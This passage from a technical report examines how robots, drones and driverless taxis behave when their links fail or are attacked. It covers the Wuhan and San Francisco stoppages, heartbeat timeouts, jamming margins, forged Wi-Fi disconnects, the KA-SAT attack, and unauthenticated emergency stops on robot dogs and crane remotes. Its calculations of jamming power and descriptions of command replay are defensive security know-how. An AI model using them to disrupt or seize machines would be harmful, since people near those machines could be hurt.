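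In August 2026 China also published a mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It sets requirements for when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). Baidu's Apollo subsidiary helped draft the standard. A June draft required cars to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance with their on-board systems, according to a commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). If the final text keeps that rule, it directly addresses the most likely cause of the Wuhan stoppage.

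### The San Francisco stoppage

A car can also get stuck while its link still works. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Many driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at junctions and stayed there.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the blackout caused a spike in these requests and a backlog. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

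Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 a minute in total. On a normal day they receive 20 requests a minute, and nobody waits long. If a blackout raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for an answer, possibly in the middle of a junction.

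*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The full effect may have been larger. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator that its records could not give a comprehensive view of how the cars had affected emergency response.

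Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that several experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile phone connection between the cars and the remote workers. Waymo's later explanation points to too many requests instead. Smith had suggested that companies might be bad at sorting and assigning requests when they get more than they can handle, which would make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so the order in which workers answered requests would have mattered.

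Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He worries most that after an earthquake, thousands of stopped taxis could block the roads that rescuers need. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes him as saying that regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

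Koopman's reading fits Waymo's account of the backlog, though the cars' design also played a part. A car needs less help if it can cross a dark junction without asking, or if it pulls over while it waits. In response to the backlog, Waymo updated the cars' software so that they recognise a regional blackout and cross dark junctions more decisively, and it promised better emergency planning.

American regulators did less than China's. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services in the state, looked into the stoppages. At a conference in January 2026, Waymo admitted to the commission that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but declined to say how many had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company apologised at a hearing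 on 2 March, where city supervisors questioned it. The city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. As of May 2026, the United States still had no federal safety law for driverless vehicles, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

Nobody has presented evidence of an attack in either city, but both stoppages show what one could achieve. If a lost connection did stop the cars in Wuhan, an attacker could stop them by disrupting the cloud service, without taking over any of the cars. In San Francisco, anything that made many cars request help at once could have overloaded the remote workers. Such an attack would do far more harm if the stopped cars blocked emergency services during a fire or another attack elsewhere in the city.

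### Stop orders and run permissions

Designers have to decide what a robot should do when it receives no messages. Under a stop order, the robot runs until it receives a command to stop, so it keeps running if no messages arrive. Under run permission, it runs only while it holds an unexpired permission, which the fleet management service keeps renewing. If the renewals stop arriving, the permission expires and the robot goes to its safe state.

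An attacker who blocks messages therefore keeps a robot running if it relies on a stop order, and stops it if it relies on run permission. Blocking a stop order is most dangerous when the robot is already malfunctioning or under the attacker's control, because the owner then cannot stop it remotely. With run permission, an attacker can halt a healthy fleet just by blocking the link or shutting down the service that issues permissions.

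Factories have relied on the second principle for decades. In a wired emergency stop circuit, current normally flows through closed contacts in every button. Pressing a button interrupts the current and stops the machine, and so does a broken wire, which is the most common fault. The principle is harder to apply to a radio link, because the link drops out much more often than a wire breaks and a stranger may be able to interrupt it from outside the building.

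The better choice depends on what an unnecessary stop costs compared with a missed one. Let *L* be the number of times a year that the robot loses its link for long enough to stop, and *S* the cost of each such stop. Let *N* be the number of times a year that the owner urgently needs to stop the robot remotely, *B* the chance that the link is down at that moment, and *M* the cost of a missed stop. Run permission is cheaper when

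*L* × *S* < *N* × *B* × *M*

Suppose a warehouse truck loses its link 20 times a year. With run permission, it stops each time, at $50 a stop, or $1,000 a year. With a stop order, it keeps running, but the owner can't stop it remotely while the link is down. If the owner needs an urgent remote stop once in ten years, the link is down 5% of the time, and a missed stop costs $500,000, the expected cost of missed stops is 0.1 × 0.05 × $500,000, or $2,500 a year, so run permission is better. If the robot is instead a taxi and each unnecessary stop on a busy road costs $5,000, those stops cost $100,000 a year. With the other figures unchanged, a stop order is then much cheaper.

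An attacker who blocks the link whenever the owner needs it raises *B* from 5% to 100%, which makes missed stops 20 times as expensive, at $50,000 a year. One who jams the link every day raises *L* from 20 to 365. The owner should therefore do the calculation for attacks as well as for ordinary faults.

Much of the difficulty disappears if the loss of permission triggers a suitable safe state instead of a power cut. A designer can also use both methods in one machine, for different actions:

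| Machine | What should need a fresh permission | What should need an explicit order | What to do when permission expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory arm | All automatic movement | Nothing | Brake, then remove power |
| Warehouse truck | All automatic driving | Nothing | Slow down and stop clear of exits and ramps |
| Humanoid | Walking and handling objects | Cutting power while it stands | Crouch or sit, then remove power |
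| Drone | Continuing the mission | Switching off the motors in flight | Land or fly back |
| Surgical robot | Movement controlled from the console | Releasing or withdrawing instruments, by staff in the room | Hold still and alert the staff |
| Driverless taxi | Accepting new passengers | Stopping in a traffic lane | Finish the trip or pull over |

If a run permission lasts an hour, a truck can work through most network failures, but a truck that an intruder has taken over may also keep running for up to an hour after the owner withdraws permission. A heartbeat with a timeout works as a very short run permission, which gives the owner control back sooner but stops the truck during brief dropouts.

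### How long to wait for a heartbeat

In this illustrative example, a robot receives ten heartbeats a second, each with an independent 5% chance of being lost. The robot stops when it misses a set number in a row.

With a limit of three, a false stop happens when three heartbeats in a row are lost after one that arrived. The chance of this is 0.95 × 0.05³, or about 0.00012 for each heartbeat. An hour contains 36,000 heartbeats, so the robot makes about four false stops an hour. With a limit of six, the chance falls to 0.95 × 0.05⁶, or about 0.000000015, which is one false stop in roughly 1,900 hours. A fleet of 50 trucks would make more than 200 false stops an hour with a limit of three, and about one every day and a half with a limit of six.

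Doubling the limit also doubles how far the robot travels before it begins to brake:

| | Stop after 3 misses | Stop after 6 misses | Added travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 0.3 seconds | 0.6 seconds | |
| Distance at 1.5 m/s (warehouse truck) | 0.45 m | 0.9 m | 0.45 m |
| Distance at 15 m/s (car in a city) | 4.5 m | 9 m | 4.5 m |

Braking adds to this distance. For the truck, an extra 45 centimetres is worth accepting to almost eliminate false stops, particularly as its scanners still protect people nearby. For the car, the extra distance is 4.5 metres, about the length of another car. But a short timeout is not necessarily safer at that speed, because a false stop in traffic can also cause a crash.

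These numbers are better than most real radio links would achieve, because lost messages tend to come in bursts. A truck that drives behind a steel shelf may lose every heartbeat until it comes out, and a jammer also blocks many messages in a row. After one lost heartbeat, the next is much more likely to be lost too, so multiplying six 5% chances together greatly underestimates the chance of losing six in a row.

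Suppose the average loss is still 5%, but after each lost heartbeat the next one has a 50% chance of being lost too. The robot then makes about 225 false stops an hour with a limit of three misses and about 28 with a limit of six. To get back to fewer than one false stop in 1,900 hours, it would have to wait for 22 misses, or 2.2 seconds. In that time the truck travels 3.3 metres and the car 33 metres.

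To choose a sensible timeout, an owner therefore has to measure how long the gaps last along the robot's real routes during a normal working day, because knowing the average loss is not enough. If a truck regularly loses contact for three seconds behind the same shelf, adding a radio access point there may help more than any change to the timeout.

### Slowing down, finishing a manoeuvre or going to a marked place

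A robot that loses its link can respond in stages, becoming more cautious the longer it goes without a signal, instead of either driving on normally or stopping at once.

The simplest first stage is to slow down. In the example with bursts, the truck could drop from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second after six misses and stop only after 22. Ignoring the time it takes to slow down, it would travel 0.9 metres at full speed and about 0.5 metres at low speed, a total of 1.4 metres instead of 3.3. It would make as few full stops as before. It would still slow down about 28 times an hour, usually for a fraction of a second, which is a nuisance but much less disruptive than stopping.

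Another option is for the robot to finish its current manoeuvre. A truck halfway through a fire door should clear the door before it stops, and one with a raised load should lower it. VDA 5050 is already similar, in that a disconnected truck drives on to its last released point. The owner can limit the risk by releasing only a short stretch at a time. If the service releases no more than 15 metres, a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second will stop within about ten seconds of losing its link. But a brief network delay may then leave working trucks waiting for their next stretch.

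A robot can also go to a marked place, such as a bay away from exits or, for a taxi, a safe spot at the roadside. To get there, it needs a stored map, a reliable estimate of its position and enough battery. If a whole fleet of warehouse trucks loses contact with the fleet manager at once, the trucks have only their own sensors to avoid one another. If they all head for the same bay, they may block each other, as the taxis did in San Francisco. Each truck should therefore have its own assigned place and approach it slowly.

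All of these responses give the robot more time to move without supervision. That is acceptable after an ordinary network failure, but it also helps an intruder who controls the main computer and has cut the link on purpose. The safety controller can limit this time and stop the robot when it runs out. For a humanoid or a drone, the controller would also have to be able to sit the robot down or land it, which makes the controller more complicated and harder to verify.

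Marked places also make a robot's behaviour predictable. Anyone who can interrupt the link can send the robot to its bay, so a bay beside an unlocked loading door would make the robot easier to steal.

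## Keeping control when a link is jammed or cut

A robot with a well-chosen safe state does little harm when it loses its link, but it stops working, and its operators can no longer see or direct it. Owners therefore also need ways to keep the link up during an attack. The right defence depends on how the attacker breaks the link. For example, a radio that withstands interference does not help if someone has cut the cable behind it.

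### What each kind of attack looks like to the robot

Most attacks look the same at first, because the heartbeats stop. To work out why, the robot or its owner needs other evidence, such as the strength of the radio signals and whether neighbouring robots have the same trouble.

| Cause | What the robot can measure | Ordinary fault that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Radio interference | Plenty of radio energy but few readable messages | A new wireless network on the same channel |
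| Forged disconnect message | A clear channel, a strong signal and an instruction to leave the network | An access point restarting |
| Flooding (swamping a server with requests) | A good radio link, but replies that slow down and then stop | An overloaded server |
| Cut cable or disabled mobile mast | No signal from the mast, or a strong signal from an access point that leads nowhere | A power cut or careless roadworks |
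| Jammed satellite positioning | No position, while other links still work | Driving indoors or between tall buildings |
| Faked satellite positioning | A position that disagrees with the wheels and scanners | Satellite signals bouncing off buildings |

Jamming takes several forms. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of research on remotely operated four-legged robots, distinguishes constant noise from reactive jamming, which starts only when the jammer detects a message. Reactive jamming uses less power and is harder to detect. Other jammers sweep across channels, send valid-looking packets that use up airtime, or interfere with the reference signals that a receiver needs to decode a message.

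None of these measurements proves that an attack is under way. Ordinary faults tend to recur in the same places, such as behind a particular steel shelf, so a loss in an unusual place or across several unrelated links is more suspicious. The robot can go to its safe state whatever the cause, but its owner needs to know the cause because a thief may have cut the link to send the trucks to their bays.

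### How power and distance decide whether jamming works

Engineers use decibels (dB) to compare the strength of the jamming at the receiver with that of the genuine signal. A difference of 10 dB means one is ten times as powerful as the other, and 3 dB means about twice as powerful.

According to the model in *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024), a signal's strength in decibels falls by 10 × *n* × log₁₀ of the factor by which the distance grows. The value of *n* is 2 in open air and often around 3 among obstacles. If the jamming and the genuine signal fade at the same rate, subtracting one from the other gives the jamming-to-signal ratio:

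*J/S* = (*P*ⱼ − *P*ₛ) + 10 × *n* × log₁₀(*d*ₛ / *d*ⱼ)

Here *P*ⱼ and *P*ₛ are the powers, in decibels, that the jammer and the genuine sender radiate towards the robot, and *d*ⱼ and *d*ₛ are their distances from it.

Suppose the warehouse truck is 20 metres from an access point that transmits at 0.1 watts. A jammer in the car park, 80 metres from the truck, transmits at 1 watt, which is 10 dB more. With *n* = 3, the jamming-to-signal ratio is 10 + 30 × log₁₀(20/80), or −8 dB, so the genuine signal is about six times as strong as the jamming. Sabouri cites a finding that constant jamming destroys practically every packet on an 18 Mbit/s Wi-Fi link once the signal is less than 4 dB stronger than the jamming. The truck's signal is 8 dB stronger, so the truck keeps its link.

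The truck then drives to 40 metres from the access point, still 80 metres from the jammer. The ratio rises to +1 dB and the truck loses its link, even though the jammer has not moved or raised its power. JED (2022), an electronic warfare magazine, also lists link length among the factors that determine how well jamming works.

By the formula, this jammer must be kept at least 2.9 times as far from the truck as the access point is. If the fence is only 60 metres from the aisles, no truck should be more than about 20 metres from an access point, so adding access points may be the cheapest protection. Walls and shelving can shift the result by several decibels in either direction, so the owner should leave a margin. The owner also has to do the calculation for the access point, because jamming there blocks the trucks' status reports even if the trucks can still receive commands.

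### Spreading the signal and hopping between frequencies

*Reading — EP for Communications*, a US Air Force Academy lesson, explains that an ordinary narrow signal is easy to jam because all its energy sits in a small part of the radio spectrum. One remedy is to spread the signal over a much wider band. The sender combines the message with a fast code, and a receiver with the same code restores the signal to its original width. This also spreads out the jamming, so less of it falls on the message.

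The advantage, called processing gain, is roughly the transmitted bandwidth divided by the bandwidth the information needs. If heartbeats and stop commands need 10 kHz and the sender spreads them over 10 MHz, the gain is 1,000, or 30 dB. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from an electronic warfare textbook, calculates the jamming margin by subtracting system losses and the signal quality the receiver needs from this gain. If these are 2 dB and 10 dB, the margin is 18 dB, so the link survives jamming about 63 times as strong as the signal.

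The table shows how far the owner must keep the same 1-watt jammer from the truck:

| | Access point 20 m from truck | Access point 40 m from truck |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wi-Fi link | 59 m | 117 m |
| Spread channel for heartbeats and stop commands | 11 m | 22 m |

A video feed benefits far less. If it needs 5 MHz, spreading it over 10 MHz gains only 3 dB, and losses cancel most of that. Owners can therefore protect a small, separate channel for heartbeats and stop commands much more easily than they can protect everything the robot sends.

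With enough power, an attacker can jam a spread-spectrum channel without knowing its code, although *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) claims this is impossible. According to the paper, spreading also requires complex design and more energy, which matters for small battery-powered devices. Several common standards, including the low-power radio standard ZigBee, use public spreading codes, so a jammer can copy them.

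Hopping is the other remedy. Both ends change frequency many times a second in an order that looks random to outsiders. Sabouri gives a typical rule, in which *K* is a secret key, *t* the current time slot and *N* the number of channels:

next channel = (current channel + code computed from *K* and *t*) mod *N*

"Mod *N*" means that the count returns to the first channel after the last. A jammer that covers all 80 channels must split its power among them, which makes its signal on each channel 19 dB weaker than if it jammed only one. It may instead jam 20 channels effectively and block a quarter of the messages.

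Losing a quarter of the heartbeats is still too much for a truck that is sent ten a second and stops after six misses in a row, because it would make about seven false stops an hour. If the sender transmits each heartbeat on two separately chosen channels, the chance of losing both copies is 1 in 16, and false stops fall to about one every 500 hours.

Frequency hopping requires both ends of the link to keep their clocks aligned. Sabouri warns that very fast hopping makes it easier for them to fall out of sync, while slow hopping lets a reactive jammer follow. The designer also has to limit how long resynchronizing may take, or hopping could interrupt the link for longer than jamming would.

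### Directional antennas

A directional antenna sends most of its signal in one direction and receives best from that direction. In the example above, an access point antenna that adds 9 dB towards the truck lowers the ratio at 40 metres from +1 dB to −8 dB, as much as halving the distance would. Many countries cap the power that Wi-Fi equipment may radiate in any direction, so the owner may not be able to use all of that gain legally for sending. The cap does not apply to receiving, and antennas on the outer walls that face inwards pick up less interference from the car park.

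A moving robot has to keep its antenna pointed the right way. A robot with several antennas can do this electronically by combining their signals so that anything arriving from the jammer's direction cancels out. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) describes such methods for Wi-Fi, including some that require only the direction of the jamming signal.

A drone can also respond to jamming by moving. *Communications-Aware NMPC for Multi-Rotor Aerial Relay Networks Under Jamming Interference* (2026) describes a control method for a drone that relays messages between a ground station and a moving partner. The method plans the drone's position and orientation to strengthen whichever of the two connections is weaker. This could help a drone with room to manoeuvre, but a truck in an aisle has few places to go.

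### Forged disconnects, flooding and wired fallbacks

One type of Wi-Fi management message tells a device to leave the network. Many older networks don't authenticate these messages, so anyone in range can send one while posing as the access point. A robot that receives one has to reconnect, and repeated forgeries can keep it off the network with far less power than jamming needs.

The solution is a feature called protected management frames, in which the access point protects each disconnect message with a secret key and the robot ignores any message that fails the check. The WPA3 security standard requires this feature, but its predecessor, WPA2, leaves it optional, so owners of older trucks should check that the trucks support it and that the network is set to require it.

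Brokers can have a similar weakness. MQTT, the messaging protocol that VDA 5050 uses, requires a broker to disconnect a robot when another device logs in under the same identifier. Tying each identifier to one robot's certificate stops an outsider from disconnecting robots this way.

Authentication is less effective against flooding because the server must do some processing on every request before rejecting it. The owner can limit how many requests each device makes and reserve part of the server's capacity for heartbeats and stop commands.

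Cables are practically immune to radio jamming. A fixed factory arm should get its commands by cable, with radio at most as a backup. A warehouse truck can't trail a cable as it drives, but it can have a wired connection at its charging bay, where staff can read its logs and load new keys while the radio is unusable. Some drones stay connected through an optical fibre that they unwind as they fly. The fibre can snag or break, so these drones still need a safe state to enter if they lose the link.

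### Finding the way without satellites

Warehouse trucks rarely use satellite positioning because its signals are weak indoors, but delivery robots and drones often depend on it. Fake signals are usually worse for them than jamming, because a robot that has lost its position can slow down or land, while one with a false position keeps going in the wrong direction. Sabouri describes attacks that gradually draw a robot off its route or make it stop short of its destination, and cites a study of ground vehicles in which 82% of attempts to push a vehicle off the road succeeded.

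A robot can detect many fake satellite signals by comparing its satellite position with its other sensor readings. If the satellites place it 30 metres to the left while its wheels and scanners show that it drove straight, it should stop relying on the satellites. But a patient attacker can shift the position slowly enough to make the difference look like normal error.

Without satellites, the robot can estimate its position from wheel rotation and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning, but errors in these measurements add up. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, a delivery robot will be 3 metres off after 300 metres, enough to put it in the road. It has to correct the estimate regularly by matching what its scanners or cameras detect against a stored map. Sabouri reports that such combinations of sensors are the most promising defence according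 to a broad review, but that nobody has yet built one specifically for four-legged robots.

### A test of switching between two links

If jamming gets through despite these defences, the robot can switch to another link. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) measured how fast a robot can switch and how much the speed matters.

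The test robot was a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research. It drove around a square with one-metre sides, taking a minute per lap. One router provided two Wi-Fi networks, one at 2.4 GHz and the other at 5 GHz. Eight seconds into a run, a fixed transmitter two to four metres from the robot sent a steady tone on the robot's channel for five seconds.

A separate radio receiver on the robot monitored the channel. Software reduced its readings to five numbers: the average, peak and variation of the power, how much of the channel was busy, and how evenly the energy was spread. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, estimated the probability of jamming from these numbers. The robot declared an attack after three consecutive estimates above 75% at 2.4 GHz or 50% at 5 GHz. The team trained this detector on recordings of normal traffic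 and of jamming instead of using a fixed power threshold, which gave false alarms when the background noise changed.

They compared three set-ups:

| Detector | How the robot changed networks | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | One Wi-Fi adapter left one network and joined the other | 6.001 seconds |
| Trained detector | One Wi-Fi adapter left one network and joined the other | 2.549 seconds |
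| Trained detector | Two adapters, each always connected to its own network | 0.141 seconds |

To switch networks, a robot with a single adapter has to disconnect, search for the other network, log in, exchange keys and restart its messaging. If the robot has two adapters, each already logged in to a different network, its computer only has to change which one it sends through.

The faster switch also kept the robot closer to its path. Over 15 runs, the typical deviation (root-mean-square) was 0.60 cm with two adapters and 2.84 cm with one, a reduction of 78.9%. Both set-ups used the same trained detector, so this is good evidence that the second adapter caused the improvement. Barajas and colleagues' results show that the worst lap with two adapters (0.88 cm) deviated more than the best lap with one (0.70 cm), although they claim the opposite.

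The 141 milliseconds exclude the time needed to detect the jamming, because timing started only when the robot flagged an attack. The fixed-threshold detector took about 0.6 seconds to flag one, and the paper doesn't give a detection time for the trained detector. If the trained detector were equally slow, a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 1.1 metres without commands, including 21 centimetres during the switch.

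The path errors may not carry over to other robots either. The TurtleBot moved at about 7 centimetres per second and received its speed commands over the network, so a gap in those commands quickly took it off course. A warehouse truck whose onboard computer steers it along a stored route would drift less.

The jammer was also easy to evade, because it sent a plain tone on one band and left the other band free. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer that follows the robot from band to band could defeat the method. They tested a single robot and plan to try more capable jammers next.

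### Running links in parallel

Sabouri recommends keeping interruptions to a four-legged robot's link under 200 milliseconds. Switching to another link after a failure typically takes about two seconds, and although a wheeled robot can stand still for that long, a legged robot halfway up a staircase cannot. The shorter limit favours sending over several links at the same time instead of waiting for one to fail.

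The 200-millisecond target comes from engineering reasoning, and Sabouri notes that nobody has yet shown failover that fast on a four-legged robot. The survey also describes a robot that remained stable with delays of up to half a second because its controller limits how much energy late commands can add to its movements. A robot that balances with its own computer will not necessarily fall during a short gap in the link. The danger is greater if it keeps following an outdated command or switches to a fallback that doesn't suit its footing. The target is sensible for stairs and rubble but probably stricter than necessary on a flat floor.

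Parallel links also work without anything having to detect the jamming first. The sender transmits each command over both links, and the robot acts on the first copy to arrive and uses the running number to discard the other. If each link independently loses 5% of its messages, the robot misses only 0.25% of them. With ten heartbeats a second and a limit of three misses, the robot would make one false stop in about 1,800 hours, compared with four an hour on a single link. It can therefore keep a short timeout without constant interruptions.

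Sending small messages over both links takes little extra bandwidth, but video may have to stay on one. Both links also need to be logged in beforehand to avoid a delay when switching. Sabouri estimates that setting up a new encrypted connection takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, while resuming an existing one takes less than 10.

Designers can also make the robot less dependent on any link. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) describes a drone that works with a ground vehicle over two links. The drone's onboard computer handles everything the drone needs to stay in the air, and the links carry only supervision, timing and status. Losing both links would interrupt the mission but would not by itself make the drone crash.

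### Hidden common causes

A second link protects a robot only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. In the TurtleBot experiment, both networks came from one router, so unplugging it would have cut off the robot completely. Other shared parts are harder to spot. Two mobile contracts from different companies may use the same mast, and a fibre line may run through the same trench as its backup. Both links may also lead to a fleet management service in one cloud account, where a stolen password or an expired certificate can cut off every robot at once.

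Even a rare fault that affects both links can account for most of the time they are down together. Suppose each of two links is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. If instead a fifth of each link's downtime comes from a power supply they share, both are down about 0.21% of the time, or 18 hours a year. The second link still helps, since one link alone would be down for 88 hours a year, but an attacker can cut both by attacking the power supply.

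To find causes that could cut both links at once, the owner can trace each link from the robot to the operator and list every device, building, power source, supplier and account it depends on. Anything on both lists is a common cause. Owners usually have to ask their mobile providers which masts their links use. The owner can then check the lists by unplugging one item at a time, which, unlike deliberate jamming, needs no radio licence.

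### The attack on the KA-SAT network

On 24 February 2022, at about the time Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disconnected tens of thousands of modems from KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers entered through a remote-access system and reached the part of the network that manages the modems. From there they sent genuine management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect.

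The attackers also flooded the network's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, CyberScoop reported, so a modem that dropped out could not reconnect. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that 40,000 to 45,000 modems were knocked offline.

The satellite outage cut the links to 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe made by the German company Enercon, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Four days later, Enercon still did not know the exact cause, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). It had ruled out a fault in its own equipment and noted that the links had failed at almost exactly the time of the invasion of Ukraine.

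Enercon said in a statement, reprinted by the wind industry site Evwind, that the turbines kept generating power in automatic mode, although The Record reported that they malfunctioned. Enercon could no longer monitor the turbines or reset them remotely after a fault, so a technician had to drive out to each faulty one. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output, so their access evidently did not depend on the disabled modems.

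Keeping the turbines running after the link was lost was the right response here. If they had needed new permission over the satellite link to keep running, the attack could have taken up to 11 gigawatts of capacity off the grid on the first day of the war. But nobody was monitoring them remotely, so Enercon had to ask their owners to report anything unusual.

The attackers used the network's own management system, so stronger radio signals would not have prevented any of this. A second KA-SAT modem on each turbine would probably have failed along with the first. Viasat's security chief later said the company had not known a large wind farm relied on its service.

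Repairs took weeks. Viasat said a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because this was often quicker. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, another reprinted company statement, reports that Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the affected turbines by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack. Enercon replaced the damaged modems at some wind farms and switched others to the mobile phone network. Many of the wind farms had no backup link, so the company prepared mobile network kits for them and advised customers to include a backup when planning every new wind farm.

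## Checking that a stop or restart command is genuine

A link that withstands jamming delivers forged commands as reliably as genuine ones. An attacker who can forge commands can stop a working robot, or restart a machine while a technician is working inside it. The robot therefore has to check that each command is genuine before acting on it, but some manufacturers have sold robots that don't.

### Stop functions that anyone could use

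Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a robot dog whose control page opens without a login. According to INCIBE's advisory *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026), anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi can trigger its emergency stop, steer it and view its live camera feeds. A second flaw lets someone with a modified app join a session without the operator noticing.

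A third vulnerability lets an attacker on the same network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026) attributes this to the lack of any cryptographic check that messages are intact and genuine. An attacker could therefore use the remote stop after locking the operator out of it.

There is no public sign of a fix. INCIBE knew of none in July, NVD has not changed its entry since the day it appeared, and Modern Robotics & A.I. repeated INCIBE's statement on 4 December. Ghost Robotics may have repaired the flaws without announcing it. Until an owner has confirmation of a fix, the main protection is strictly controlling who can join the robot's network.

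An earlier case involved the Go1, a robot dog from Unitree. Vice's *Hacker Finds Kill Switch for Submachine Gun-Wielding Robot Dog* reports that a particular radio signal triggered a cut-off switch on the robot's power board. A researcher known as d0tslash copied the signal with a handheld device, and the robot collapsed. Tenable's *CVE-2022-2675* (2022) records that anyone within normal radio range could power down certain Go1 versions without authentication, and that other models may have the same weakness.

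The problem also affects much heavier machines. In January 2019 the security company Trend Micro (2019) announced a study of the handheld radio remotes that control industrial machinery. *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) described five kinds of attack: replaying a recorded command, forging a new one, abusing the emergency stop, pairing an unauthorised remote with the machine, and reprogramming a remote. Computer Weekly reported that recorded messages stayed valid indefinitely and that the weaknesses affected seven of the largest makers.

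According to TrendAI's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers*, the researchers could even switch a machine back on after its operator had issued an emergency stop, because the remotes relied on decades-old private radio protocols designed for safety at the expense of security. Trend Micro sells security products, but its team demonstrated these attacks on real equipment. Some of that equipment may still be in service, since SecureWorld reports that the team found remotes in use for more than 15 years.

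### What a sound command contains

A well-designed command has five parts, and each one prevents a different abuse:

| Part of the command | What the robot checks | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Machine identity | It matches the identity stored in this robot | Using one robot's command on another |
| Action | This sender may order it | Using permission to stop a robot to restart it |
| Counter | It is higher than the last one accepted from this sender | Replay |
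| Expiry time | It has not passed and is not too far ahead | Delayed delivery |
| Signature or keyed check value | It matches all the other parts | Forgery and alteration |

The signature or check value has to cover everything else in the message. If it left out the machine identity, an attacker could redirect a genuine command to a different truck. The robot should also verify the signature or check value before updating its stored counter. Otherwise, a forged message with a very high counter would make the robot reject every genuine command that followed.

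In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe a similar format for robots that take their plans from a language model. It covers a whole mission, including the objects and areas the robot may use, but the same precautions apply to a single stop command. They warn against comparing the machine identity with a name supplied by the network, because an attacker can rewrite that name. The robot needs a trusted identity of its own, for example in a security chip. This matters most when a small service robot and a powerful industrial arm understand the same commands.

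They also point out that a counter works only if the robot keeps its latest value. If a truck resets its counter to zero whenever someone changes the battery, or restores it from an old backup, the truck may accept recorded commands again. The counter should therefore be stored in memory that survives a power cut and that nobody can set back to an earlier value.

The expiry time blocks some delayed commands that the counter would allow. Suppose an operator sends a restart command at 9:00, but an attacker records it and jams the truck's receiver. The operator gives up and sends a technician. The truck never received the command, so the command's counter value is still valid. If the attacker sends the recording at 9:20, the truck could start moving while the technician is working on it. If the command had expired five seconds after 9:00, the truck would reject it.

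A simple rolling code changes with each button press, and an old code stops working once the receiver has accepted a newer one. One weakness is that a code that never reached the receiver can remain valid. Trend Micro's *Demonstrating Command Injection and E-Stop Abuse Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* recommends rolling codes "or better", and one improvement is to give each code an expiry time.

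Expiry times need a reasonably accurate clock. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in a month. After a month in storage, a truck's clock would therefore be too inaccurate to enforce a five-second limit. The time also has to come from a trusted source, since an attacker who can set the clock back can make expired commands valid again.

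A robot can avoid the clock problem by sending the operator's console a fresh random number, which the console must include in its command. A recording of an earlier command then contains the wrong number. This method needs a working link in both directions and an extra exchange of messages, so it suits restarts better than stops.

### How long the check value must be

An attacker without the key can still guess the check value. A 32-bit check value has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. At 100 guesses a second, trying them all takes about 497 days.

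An attacker who could keep trying values against one unchanging message would find the right one after about 250 days on average. A short expiry time prevents this by making the attacker start again with a new message every few seconds. Each guess then has a separate 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right, and the chance of at least one success in 497 days is about 63%.

That may be enough for one truck, but an attacker who can reach a whole fleet can guess at every robot simultaneously:

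| Length of check value | Time to make as many guesses as there are values, one robot | Same total across 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
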